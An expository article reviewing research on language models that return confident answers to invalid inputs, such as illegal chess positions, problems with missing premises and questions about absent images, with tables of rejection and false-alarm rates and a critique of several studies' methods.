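# Language models that return confident numbers for invalid inputs

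## What counts as an invalid input, and how rejection is scored

An input is invalid if it has no answer because it breaks a rule, contradicts itself, leaves out something essential or describes a state that cannot exist. Language models often answer such inputs anyway. For example, a user might paste in a chess position that has no black king and ask for its score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn, the unit chess programs use to state how far one side is ahead), and the model might return "+150".

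A score of +150 normally means that White is better by about a pawn and a half. But each side in chess always has exactly one king, so no legal game reaches this position, and it has no true score for the reply to overstate or understate. The reply still looks like a good answer because it is a signed whole number of moderate size, in the right unit. This exchange is invented, but real models also fail to reject illegal positions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) sent six models 500 illegal positions each, some of them without a black king, and the models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them.

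Two questions need separating here. Does the output have the right shape? And does the input have an answer? An output with the requested shape is well-formed, whatever its truth, and "+150" is well-formed. The input can be well-formed too. Chess programs usually read positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code in which letters stand for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. Here is the starting position with the black king removed:

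`rnbq1bnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQ - 0 1`

A format check accepts a written chess position if it has eight ranks of eight squares and uses only permitted characters. A semantic check tests whether the input describes something that can exist and has an answer, so it rejects the same position if the number of kings is wrong.

Software that calls a model normally uses a parser to extract the expected field from the reply and pass it on. Suppose a model counts the kings in a normal chess position, finds both, and writes "+150". Another time, it skips the count and writes "+150" for a position with no black king. The parser receives the same four characters both times, so any test of those characters alone, such as whether they form a number or fall within range, must give the same result. Evidence that a check took place has to come from elsewhere, such as a second program that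 inspects the input. An extra field reading "position checked: yes" is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model generates it the same way it generates the score.

### Six kinds of invalid input

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The user never supplied the thing in question | "How many people are in this photograph?", with no photograph attached |
| Malformed | The text breaks its own notation | A FEN line with seven ranks |
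| Rule-breaking | The notation is sound but the content breaks a rule of the domain | A white pawn on the first rank |
| Underdetermined | More than one answer fits | The area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 20 cm |
| Contradictory | The statements cannot all be true | The perimeter of a right triangle with sides 3 and 4 and hypotenuse 6 |
| Physically impossible | The figures describe a state that cannot exist | The stress in a disk spinning above the speed at which it bursts |

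It is easy to get a number from most of these inputs. Assuming the rectangle is a square gives 25 square centimetres, and simply adding the triangle's sides gives 13.

Models often fail to flag even a missing input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without attaching any image. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there were ninety-eight people in the image.

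A format check would catch a missing attachment but is less useful when the wrong thing is attached. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports "mirage" answers to such inputs at rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models that accept images. It uses a simple pixel test to screen out blank or noisy images. A genuine image that is unrelated to the question is harder to detect.

Checking gets harder in much the same way for the other kinds of invalid input. A parser can reject a FEN line with seven ranks, and a few lines of code can find a pawn on the first rank. The spinning disk is harder to check because you first have to work out the speed at which it bursts, which is much of the original problem.

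These categories can overlap. If a gauge reading conflicts with what mechanics predicts for a beam, the problem could be called contradictory or physically impossible, depending on whether the laws of mechanics count as part of the statement. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, divide the flaws in some of their problems slightly differently, into missing data, contradictory data, physically impossible data, a false premise, and a "mechanism" (a structure that is free to move and so cannot carry its load). Validity also depends on the question, because the position without a black king has no score but still has a definite number of white pawns.

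### Rejection, refusal and low confidence

Rejection means saying that an input is invalid or withholding the requested value. Researchers often use the broader term "abstention" for any case in which a model declines to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, lists three reasons for abstaining: the question may have no answer, the model may have too little confidence in its response, or the question or response may conflict with human values.

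A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is refusing on policy grounds; the question has an answer, but the model withholds it. A model that is asked to score a chess position with no black king and replies "perhaps +150, but I am not sure" expresses low confidence but still treats the position as having a score. A user who relies on that number is no better off for the hedge. Only a reply such as "Black has no king, so there is no score to give" rejects the input. "Confident" here means only that a reply gives its answer without qualification, and does not refer to a measured probability.

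The mirage figure is probably lower than the share of replies that failed to reject the input. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 as an automatic judge and excluded any reply that mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A hedged guess at the size of the crowd was therefore not counted, although it also fails to reject the input.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that low confidence was a poor warning sign for invalid inputs in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. He used 500 ordinary questions from a web forum and 500 from the same forum that rested on a false assumption, and measured how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated the two groups. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen sound question gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen question with a false assumption, so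 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.58.

Simple classifiers that Wagner trained on the models' internal activations did better, at 0.69 to 0.73. On another set of questions the same kind of classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that was probably an artefact, since a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. The activations therefore contain a modest signal that a question is unsound, but the confidence score mostly fails to reflect it. Confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones when the question had an answer, so a confidence cut-off may remove some wrong answers to those questions while still letting through fluent answers to unsound ones.

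### Four outcomes and three rates

Accuracy on valid inputs cannot show whether a model checks its inputs. In the mirage experiments, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual scores on six visual benchmarks with the images removed. A test of rejection needs both valid and invalid items, and it has four basic outcomes.

| | The model answers | The model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid input** | Solved, if the answer is right | False alarm |
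| **Invalid input** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A wrong answer to a valid input falls outside these four. It lowers the number of problems solved but is neither a miss nor a false alarm.

Some tests go further and build their items in pairs. A valid twin is a problem with an answer, and its flawed twin is the same problem after the test's builder has made it impossible, often by changing a single figure. Three rates follow:

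- Rejection rate = invalid inputs rejected ÷ all invalid inputs.
- False-alarm rate = valid inputs rejected ÷ all valid inputs.
- Joint success = pairs in which the model solves the valid twin and rejects the flawed one ÷ all pairs.

A hypothetical test has 20 pairs, each with one valid and one invalid item. Model A rejects all 40 items. Model B solves every valid item and rejects 15 of the invalid ones. Model C also solves every valid item but rejects none of the invalid ones.

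| | Rejection rate | False-alarm rate | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20/20 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Model B | 15/20 = 75% | 0/20 = 0% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Model C | 0/20 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% |

Model A has a perfect rejection rate but is useless, because it rejects everything. Models B and C tie on false alarms, even though Model C rejects nothing. Joint success singles out Model B but gives the other two the same zero, so the separate rates are still needed to tell them apart. Joint success also can't be calculated from the totals. If Model B had solved only 16 of its valid items, its joint success could be anywhere from 11 to 15 pairs, depending on how many of the problems it failed to solve were the twins of the flaws it missed.

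As a baseline, a model that rejected half of all items at random and solved the rest would score about 50% on both rejection and false alarms, and about 25% on joint success.

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b behaves much like Model A. It was one of 14 models that Yang and Wang tested on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid and a flawed version. It rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time citing only the difficulty of computing the answer by hand. If the test had included only flawed problems, the model would have been scored as finding a third of the flaws, though it found none.

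False alarms matter more in use than a test split evenly between valid and invalid inputs suggests, because most real inputs are presumably valid. If 20 of 1,000 inputs are invalid, a model that rejects 75% of invalid inputs and 5% of valid ones will correctly reject 15 and wrongly reject 49. More than three quarters of its rejections are then mistakes, and a user who sees enough of these may well start to ignore the correct rejections too.

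Efforts to make models reject more invalid inputs often make them reject valid ones too. Wagner found that instructing a model to check the premises of each question made it dispute sound and false premises alike, with 57% false challenges. Training can have a similar effect. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), one training recipe cut the rate of answers based on blank or wrong images from 0.450–0.882 to 0.029–0.181, but the trained models also declined some valid images.

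Rejection rates from different tests are hard to compare unless the prompts match. Hu and colleagues told their models to check each chess position and return an empty value if it was illegal. One of Yang and Wang's prompts did not mention that a problem might be flawed, although it did offer "cannot solve" as a possible status.

### Three ways to miss

A rejection rate measures how often a model fails to reject invalid inputs, but not why. Given the position with no black king, a model might discuss White's lead in development and answer +150 without considering the kings. It might instead go through the pieces, wrongly list a black king on an empty square, and conclude that the position is legal. Or it might write that Black has no king and still report +150.

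The model may have produced that last reply by putting a king back on the board and scoring the corrected position. This is a repair, and the number applies to a position the user did not submit. Or the model may have produced a number for the impossible position itself. In either case, a person who reads the whole reply can see the objection, but a program that reads only the score will miss it. In engineering problems, the reply may even include a separate field that marks the problem as "solved" while the text describes the flaw.

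The three failures need different remedies. If the model never checked the input, an instruction to check it or a separate validator may help. An instruction alone is of little use if the model checks the board but misreads it. If the model has already described the flaw, the problem is how it reports it.

Telling these three classes apart takes judgement. Yang and Wang used two AI raters to sort 232 misses into the classes, without telling the raters which model had written each reply. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but no human expert checked the labels, and Yang and Wang settled on the three classes only after seeing where the raters disagreed. A label saying that a model never checked the input also describes only the visible reply. The model may have registered the flaw internally without writing about it, and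 Wagner's results on internal activations suggest that this may sometimes happen.

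## Illegal chess positions that receive a score

Chess has complete written rules, and a short program can apply most of them, so one can usually say exactly what is wrong with an illegal position. Some faults are typing errors, while others occur in positions that look normal but could never arise in a game.

A FEN line has six fields with spaces between them. Here is a legal position with only three pieces:

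`8/8/8/3k4/8/8/3K4/3R4 w - - 0 1`

The first field describes the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with slashes between the ranks. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's, so `3k4` means three empty squares, the black king on d5 and four more empty squares. White has a king on d2 and a rook on d1. The `w` means that White is to move. The first hyphen means that neither side can still castle, and the second means that no pawn has just advanced two squares (which might allow an "en passant" capture). The last two numbers count the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the full moves of the game. Here they are only default values, since 29 of the 32 pieces could not have gone before White's first move.

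Chess engines are programs that search ahead through possible moves. Their centipawn scores are estimates, even for legal positions, based on material and on factors such as king safety and piece activity. Some programs score from White's side and others from the side to move, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which. Hu and colleagues use the same three pieces on the same squares as a worked example, and give a score of +250 from Stockfish, a leading open-source engine. That score, equivalent to a lead of two and a half pawns, understates the advantage, because king and rook against a lone king is a forced win.

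### From a typing error to an impossible history

Small changes to this position make it invalid in ways that are progressively harder to detect.

| Change | FEN | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One rank has nine squares | `8/8/8/3k5/8/8/3K4/3R4 w - - 0 1` | Add up the rank |
| No black king | `8/8/8/8/8/8/3K4/3R4 w - - 0 1` | Count the kings |
| Extra white pawn on h1 | `8/8/8/3k4/8/8/3K4/3R3P w - - 0 1` | Look along the first rank |
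| White king on e2 | `8/8/8/3k4/8/8/4K3/3R4 w - - 0 1` | Work out which pieces attack the black king |
| White bishop on a1 behind a pawn on b2 | `8/8/8/3k4/8/8/1P1K4/B7 w - - 0 1` | Reason about earlier moves |

The line with nine squares in a rank does not describe a chessboard. The next two do, but anyone who knows the rules can see what is wrong. Each side always has one king. A pawn can never be on the first rank, because white pawns start on the second rank and only move forward, and a black pawn that reaches the first rank must become another piece.

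The position with the king on e2 is harder to recognize as illegal, because every piece is on a square it could legally occupy. With the white king off the d-file, the rook on d1 attacks the black king on d5, and it is White's turn. Black must therefore have ended the previous move in check, which the rules forbid. Seeing this requires checking that d2, d3 and d4 are empty. Changing the `w` to a `b`, making it Black's turn, would make the position legal, because White could have just moved the king from d2 to e2 and uncovered the check.

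The last position is illegal because of the bishop on a1, although neither king is in check and the material is unremarkable. A bishop can only reach a1 through b2, where there is a white pawn. White pawns never move backwards, so this one has been on b2 since the game began and the bishop could not have passed it. The bishop can't be a promoted pawn either, since promotion happens on the eighth rank and the new bishop would also have to pass through b2 to reach a1.

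This argument holds for ordinary chess, but in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before play, a bishop can start on a1, so the same FEN line describes a reachable position. The line doesn't show which game the players intended.

Whether a model should reject this last position, with the trapped bishop, depends on what the user wants. A score concerns what can happen next, and the rules define every legal move from here on. An engine could play the position out, and White should win, so a score is at least meaningful. If Black has no king, White has nothing to checkmate, and if the black king is under attack on White's turn, the rules don't provide for a next move. A user copying a diagram from a book would still want to know about the bishop, because it probably means a piece is on the wrong square.

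### What a rule checker catches

python-chess' *Core* documents how this Python chess library reads and checks positions in two separate steps. Reading a FEN line raises an error only if the text is malformed, like the rank with nine squares. To check whether the position makes sense, a program also has to call either `is_valid()` or `status()`, which also lists the faults. Without this second call, the library gives no warning about a missing king. It sets up the board and carries on with what the developers call a kind of "pseudo-chess".

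The second call catches the missing king, the pawn on h1 and the check on the wrong player's turn. It also tests for surplus kings, invalid castling rights and combinations of checking pieces that no legal move could produce. It has no flag for the trapped bishop. The developers state that a valid status does not mean a game can reach the position.

One of the flags, `TOO_MUCH_MATERIAL`, does concern the history of the game. It marks sets of pieces that no sequence of legal moves could produce. For example, a side with eight pawns cannot have two dark-squared bishops, because it started with one and could only have gained another by promoting a pawn. But the check uses only which pieces are on the board and the colour of the bishops' squares, not the pieces' exact positions, so it doesn't flag the bishop on a1.

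These details vary between releases. The version in python-chess' *Source code for chess* has separate flags for too many pawns and too many pieces of each colour. Such counts would accept a side with eight pawns and two queens if it had lost another piece.

The library can also help a program repair a position. One function returns only the position's valid castling rights. The call does not change the board, but a program can write the result back to it. If the program does this before requesting a score, the score is for the corrected position, and the user won't know unless the programmer adds a message.

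Running a checker like this before the model takes almost no compute and would catch most of the faults described here. Hu and colleagues recommend such validation. They would also test whether legal play could have led to the position, which the library's status check does not do.

### What a chess engine assumes

A chess engine normally gets its positions from a program that has already enforced the rules move by move, so it has little need to check them again and searches from whatever position it receives. Hu and colleagues give an example with a white king on h2, a white pawn on g1 and a black king on b8. A white pawn cannot legally be on g1, yet Stockfish scored the position at +5.11 pawns. They say Stockfish treated it as an ordinary ending of king and pawn against king, and that engines often keep evaluation separate from their legality checks.

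Language models are therefore not the only systems that give plausible scores to illegal positions. But a language model can reply in words, so a user can reasonably expect it to say that the position is illegal. The example also shows why an engine is a poor reference for illegal positions, since a model that agreed with Stockfish here would be wrong in the same way.

### Six models and 500 illegal positions

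Hu and colleagues generated boards by playing random legal moves from the starting position, then broke one rule at a time while keeping the rest of the FEN line well-formed. The faults included missing or extra kings, both kings in check at once, pawns on the first or eighth rank, impossible castling rights and inconsistent en passant squares. The team gave the 500 positions to six models with the same prompt they used for legal ones. To pass, a model had to say that the position was illegal, give no score and suggest no move. Any number or move counted as a failure, even with a caveat.

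| Model | Illegal positions rejected (of 500) | Rejection rate | Mean error on legal positions, in centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 | 96.0% | 595 |
| GPT-5.1 | 450 | 90.0% | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 411 | 82.2% | 394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 397 | 79.4% | 330 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 278 | 55.6% | 736 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 221 | 44.2% | 443 |

The gap between Kimi and Claude is 14 positions and could easily be chance. The other gaps between neighbours in the table are too large to be chance. The rates are for models from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced all of them.

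The last column gives the average distance between a model's score and Stockfish's on legal positions. Claude came closest to Stockfish but ranked fourth at rejecting illegal positions, while Gemini ranked fifth for accuracy and rejected the most. The rank correlation between accuracy and rejection is 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Six models are too few to establish much, but there is no sign here that models that score legal positions more accurately are also better at rejecting illegal ones.

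The accuracy figures also need care, because a few enormous scores can dominate an average. In one case Gemini returned +8,500 for a position that Stockfish scored at +871. Both numbers mean White is winning, but that reply alone would add about 15 centipawns to the mean error over 500 positions. Gemini's fifth place may therefore be partly due to exaggerated scores.

Another experiment suggests that some of the scores depend only loosely on the board. Rotating a board with no pawns does not change who is winning, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction. Yet GPT-5.1's scores for the original and rotated boards differed by 2,531 centipawns on average, and Claude's differed by 627. GPT-5.1 was still the second-best model at rejecting illegal positions, so a good rejection rate does not mean that a model's scores for legal positions are sound.

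### Problems with the test

Hu and colleagues do not report how often Gemini rejected legal positions by mistake. Gemini scored legal positions in the other experiments, so it cannot have rejected everything, but its error rate on them is unknown. This gap is especially important because the boards came from random play, which leaves pieces on squares where no sensible player would put them. A model could do very well on these 500 positions by calling every strange-looking board illegal, without checking the rules. Matched legal and illegal versions of each position, like Yang and Wang's pairs of mechanics problems, would have exposed this shortcut.

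The results are also not broken down by type of fault. If most of the 500 positions had a missing king or a pawn on the first rank, a 96% rejection rate would be weak evidence that the model can reject positions where it has to work out which pieces attack the king.

Some of the positions may have been legal. One of the listed faults is having too many dark-squared bishops, but a player who has promoted a pawn can have two. Another is having castling rights while the king is in check, but check only prevents castling on that move, and the FEN field records the right to castle later. Unless the researchers screened out such cases, a model that gave an accurate score for a legal position would have counted as failing.

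The scoring rules also conflict. Hu and colleagues allow partial credit when a model points out that the position is illegal but still gives a score marked "undefined", and then say that any number is a failure, even with a caveat. Later they define failure only as returning a numerical score. A reply that objects to the position and suggests a move without giving a score would pass under this later definition but fail under the earlier one.

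Hu and colleagues' separate count of "hallucinations", meaning scores given to illegal positions, also doesn't match their rejection table. The table implies that Gemini failed to reject 20 positions, but Gemini has only 7 hallucinations. For Claude the figures are 103 and 26, for DeepSeek 279 and 97, and for Grok 222 and 117. The hallucination counts could be lower because the definition is narrower, since a reply that contained a move but no score would not count. That cannot explain why GPT-5.1 has 52 hallucinations when it failed to reject only 50 positions. The 52 is what remains of its 2,091 errors after subtracting 1,544 inconsistent scores for equivalent positions and 495 missed tactics.

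The percentages in the rejection table match its raw counts, so they may well be right. But the discrepancy is a reason to treat them as approximate and to give more weight to the wide gap between the top and bottom of the table than to any single figure.

Hu and colleagues discuss only one example of a hallucination in detail, a position with a pawn on g1, and they conclude that it wasn't one. DeepSeek returned a score of 10,000. Their software flagged this as a hallucination because it differed from Stockfish's score, but they decided that 10,000 was a code for an illegal or finished position and that DeepSeek had correctly rejected it. This reading is generous, because a huge positive number is also a natural way to indicate that White is winning, and elsewhere they treat engine scores above 10,000 as decisive. Under their own rule, any number should have counted as a failure. Even if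 the score was meant as a rejection, a program that expected a score would have treated it as a won game for White.

Hu and colleagues ran Grok with its reasoning mode switched off because, when given chess notation, that mode used far more time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the other models. This kept time and token use comparable, but it also removed the step in which Grok might have checked the board, so 55.6% is weak evidence of what the model could do with reasoning on. They do not give the equivalent settings for the other five models. A Lichess reviewer noted in *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* that they also leave out the temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

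### Three explanations for the scores

Hu and colleagues argue that a score for an illegal position implies a "disconnect between the model's output formatting layer and its semantic verification layer". This is a reasonable description of the behaviour, because the reply has the right form and either no check took place or the check had no effect on the answer. But it is misleading about how the model works. Large language models are generally transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. No layer in a transformer is set aside for formatting or verification, so the model has no such parts to become disconnected, although software outside it can enforce an output format.

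They also offer a geometric explanation. Legal positions make up a tiny fraction of all possible FEN lines. A neural network tends to learn a smooth function, so inputs with similar internal representations get similar outputs. If you delete the `k` from a legal line, the model's internal representation is still close to that of a legal position, so the line gets a similar score. On this account, the model lacks a "rejection boundary" where its output switches sharply from a score to an objection, and its certainty stays about the same as the input goes from legal to illegal.

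This explanation may be true, but the study doesn't test it, because Hu and colleagues did not measure the models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent text inside a network) or how certain the models were of their outputs. The explanation also has to account for Gemini, which rejected 96% of the positions. They suggest that Gemini has learned a sharp boundary, and that this amounts to learning the grammar of FEN as a hard constraint. But they had deliberately kept the illegal lines grammatical, so a model that had learned only the grammar would have accepted all of them.

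A better test would use pairs of lines that are almost identical but differ in legality. The position with the white king on e2 is illegal with White to move and legal with Black to move, and the two lines differ by one letter. A model that computed the attacks would reject only the version with White to move, while one that relied on resemblance would probably treat both the same way.

Their remaining explanation is that safety training on human feedback penalised Gemini and Claude for answering invalid inputs, which they infer from the two models' low hallucination counts. They present no evidence about how any of the six companies trained its model. The argument is especially weak for Claude, because it is based on Claude's 26 hallucinations and not on the 103 illegal positions that Claude failed to reject. Differences in settings could also be responsible. Gemini 2.5 Flash can run with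 or without a reasoning step, and if it used one here while Grok did not, that may explain part of the gap between them.

### Whether models know the rules

The rejection rates do not explain why the models missed these faults, but tests of chess knowledge can at least show whether a model knows the rules and can read the board.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 models on 3,500 chess questions, including 1,100 on basic rules and reading the board. For these 1,100, the models had to list every piece and its square, find all the legal moves, name the pieces giving check, or write the FEN line that results from a series of up to 15 moves. Answers had to be completely correct, so leaving out one legal move made the whole answer wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on these questions, but only 40% when choosing the correct centipawn score from five options, where guessing would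 give 20%.

At least one leading model of 2025 could therefore do most of what is needed to recognize the illegal positions above. Listing the pieces is enough to reveal a missing king or a pawn on h1, and naming the piece that gives check is much like noticing that the rook on d1 attacks the king on d5. But Wen and colleagues built all their questions from real games and puzzles, so none tests whether a model will object to an illegal position. In the check question, they tell the model that the side to move is in check and ask only which piece is responsible, whereas a request for a score contains no hint that there is anything to look for.

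General chess ability does not seem to explain which models reject illegal positions either. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the most but scored only 29% overall on Wen and colleagues' questions, even with reasoning. DeepSeek Chat rejected the fewest, yet DeepSeek V3.1 scored 39.6% without reasoning. This is only suggestive, because DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek V3.1 may not be the same version.

Misreading the board is a problem even for strong models. In one puzzle, GPT-5 placed a white knight on f6 instead of g6, as if it had skipped the `1` in the rank `p2bp1Np`. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score rose from 24.1% to 31.0%, and that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 14.5% to 23.5%. Such mistakes could make a model flag a legal position or miss an illegal one, because a misplaced rook can create an illegal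 check that isn't there or hide one that is. GPT-5 also sometimes claimed that a question had no answer when it had one, a kind of error that the illegal-position test did not measure.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points in the models that Wen and colleagues tested both with and without it. GPT-5 improved from 44.0% to 79.3%, but used about seven times as many tokens per question. The Lichess review describes a similar result from Pleiss and colleagues (2026), who placed up to ten pieces a side at random and kept only the valid positions. Without reasoning, the GPT models they tested suggested a legal move only about a quarter of the time. A moderate amount of reasoning eliminated nearly all the illegal moves. The boards in the illegal-position test were also unfamiliar, so models answering without reasoning may have struggled to apply rules that they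 could apply with it.

To find out whether a model can apply a rule but fails to do so when scoring a position, a researcher would have to test the same model on the same position in two separate conversations. For the position with the white king on e2, the researcher would first ask which white pieces attack the black king, then start a new conversation and ask only for a score. If the model named the rook in the first conversation and returned +500 in the second, that would show that it could find the attack but did not use it when asked for a score.

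## Mathematics problems that have no answer

The chess results do not show whether the models noticed anything wrong with a position before scoring it. Unsolvable mathematics problems give better evidence, because models usually write out their working and a researcher can often make an unsolvable version of a solvable problem by changing a few words.

### Five ways to break a problem

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They took about 40,000 problems, mainly from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable with one of five edits. The model could choose the edit that suited each problem or leave it unchanged, because some edits are too obvious to be a useful test (a clock showing 25:15, for example).

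| Edit | Original problem | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | Consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 are on a blackboard. Someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. Which one? | "Beginning with 1" is missing |
| Make key information ambiguous | Average the least elements of all 1,000-element subsets of the numbers 1 to 2015 | The subsets come from "some positive integers" |
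| Impose unrealistic conditions | A polynomial equals 1 at 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 3n − 2 | The list ends at 3n − 1, which it can never reach |
| Ask about an unrelated object | What angle do a clock's hands form at 2:15? | What is "the previous angle"? |
| Delete the question | Five consecutive integers starting with a have average b. What is the average of five starting with b? | Only the first sentence remains |

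An invented problem shows how a number can remain after these edits. Nina earns $15 an hour and works 8 hours a day, 5 days a week. How much does she earn in a week? The answer is $15 × 8 × 5 = $600.

If you delete "5 days a week", you can only work out that she earns $120 for each day she works. A model that assumes an ordinary working week will still answer $600, as in the original problem. If you instead change the 5 to a 9, the condition is unrealistic. A model might reduce the 9 days to seven and answer $840, or just multiply the three figures and answer $1,080.

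Song and colleagues report how two models answered the blackboard problem with "beginning with 1" deleted. One answered 37 by assuming that the board had held 18 numbers. That answer fits, since the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 average 35 7/17. But removing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69, 40 from 10 to 61, or 21 from 18 to 52 gives the same average, so the edited problem has four possible answers. The other model, which had been trained on SUM, correctly rejected the problem but wrongly claimed that infinitely many combinations would fit.

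Some of the labels are wrong. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 edited problems and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits to be correct. If a model correctly solves a problem that the edit failed to break, an automatic scorer will count this as a miss. Even after discussing their differences, the two reached only moderate agreement (final kappa 0.519), so people with relevant expertise also found it hard to tell which problems had no answer. The smaller test set is more reliable because people verified every problem in it.

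### Longer replies, fewer rejections

In April 2025, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested what happens when a problem lacks something it needs. They define a missing premise as one whose removal takes a problem from exactly one valid answer to none or several. They built four sets of problems:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
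- 300 school problems with the wrong question attached, such as a story about Paco's cookies that ends by asking how many pencils "she" has.
- 582 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems, each with one figure removed.
- 58 competition problems, each with a necessary condition removed. (The published percentages fit 52 problems better than 58.)

The models got each question without a system prompt, so they had no warning of a flaw. GPT-4o then used the last two paragraphs of each reply to classify it as either giving an answer or noting that information was missing.

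Ten of the twelve models rejected at least 84% of the mismatched questions, and the other two rejected about 57%. The GSM8K problems were harder, because a model has to work out that it needs the missing figure. The first three models in this table answer directly, while the others are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems rejected | Tokens per reply, flawed | Tokens per reply, valid |
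|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o1-mini | 40.0% | 1.2% | 762 | 449 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The reasoning models wrote between 1.7 and 3.9 times as much about the flawed problems as about the valid ones, while the other three models wrote slightly less. The extra text mostly didn't lead to more rejections. The exception, o1, had the highest rejection rate in the table, so a model can reason at length and still reject a problem.

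Every model rarely rejected valid problems. Gemini 1.5 rejected more than three times as many flawed problems as DeepSeek-R1, with almost no increase in rejections of valid ones. The low rejection rates for flawed problems therefore do not come from a strict trade-off in which catching more flaws means rejecting many valid problems.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each paragraph of four reasoning models' replies for doubt, meaning any suggestion that the answer depended on something unstated. On the GSM8K problems, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained doubt, which first appeared in about the second paragraph on average, yet the model rejected only 16.5% of these problems. For the other three models, 83.3% to 100% of replies contained doubt, which first appeared between the second and fourth paragraphs on average.

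These figures probably overstate how often the models identified the flaw. Fan and colleagues do not give the same rates for valid problems, where reasoning models also often question their own work. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" 3.5 times per reply on valid problems and 14.4 times on flawed ones. GPT-4o's judgements about individual paragraphs were also unstable, so the researchers ran each check three times.

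One problem says that Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and asks for the original price, without giving the discount. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that there was no way to calculate this from the information given, then considered standard discounts, sales tax and whether this was a trick question. About thirty paragraphs later, it settled on a 25% discount as the most plausible assumption and answered $26. GPT-4o asked for the discount instead.

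A language model's final answer does not have to agree with a doubt it expressed earlier, because the model generates each token from all the preceding text. If it writes that a price cannot be calculated, it becomes more likely to reject the problem, but that sentence is only part of the text. Any possible discounts and sample calculations it writes afterward make a number more likely, as does the request for a price in the question.

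Training probably strengthens this tendency. A model that has practised only on problems with answers, and was rewarded for matching them, has never been rewarded for saying that a problem cannot be solved. Fan and colleagues suspect that training also does too little to limit the length of replies, and they showed that another model can easily pick up the habit. After they trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the undefined formulas, it wrote longer replies to GSM8K problems and rejected fewer of the flawed ones.

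Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because different companies built them from different data. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing two reasoning models against the ordinary models they were trained from. On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions abstained less often, by an average of 24%. They also abstained less on such questions in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training is meant to improve.

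Their benchmark covers much more than mathematics, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, unknown answers, outdated facts and missing context. Across the Llama models they tested, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size barely affected the average abstention rate. Giving one reasoning model more reasoning tokens made it more accurate on solvable problems, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one mathematics set and fell on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. The reasoning text also contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did, much as in the missing-premise study.

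When a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) described when to abstain, both kinds of model abstained more often, without a significant increase in wrongful abstentions. Wagner's instruction to check premises did worse, leading to many false challenges, so the wording and the models probably matter. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

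Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which their makers have since replaced, so the percentages do not describe current systems.

### Evidence from inside the model

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues examined whether models can tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones even when their final answers don't show it. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems from SUM. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable or lacked information.

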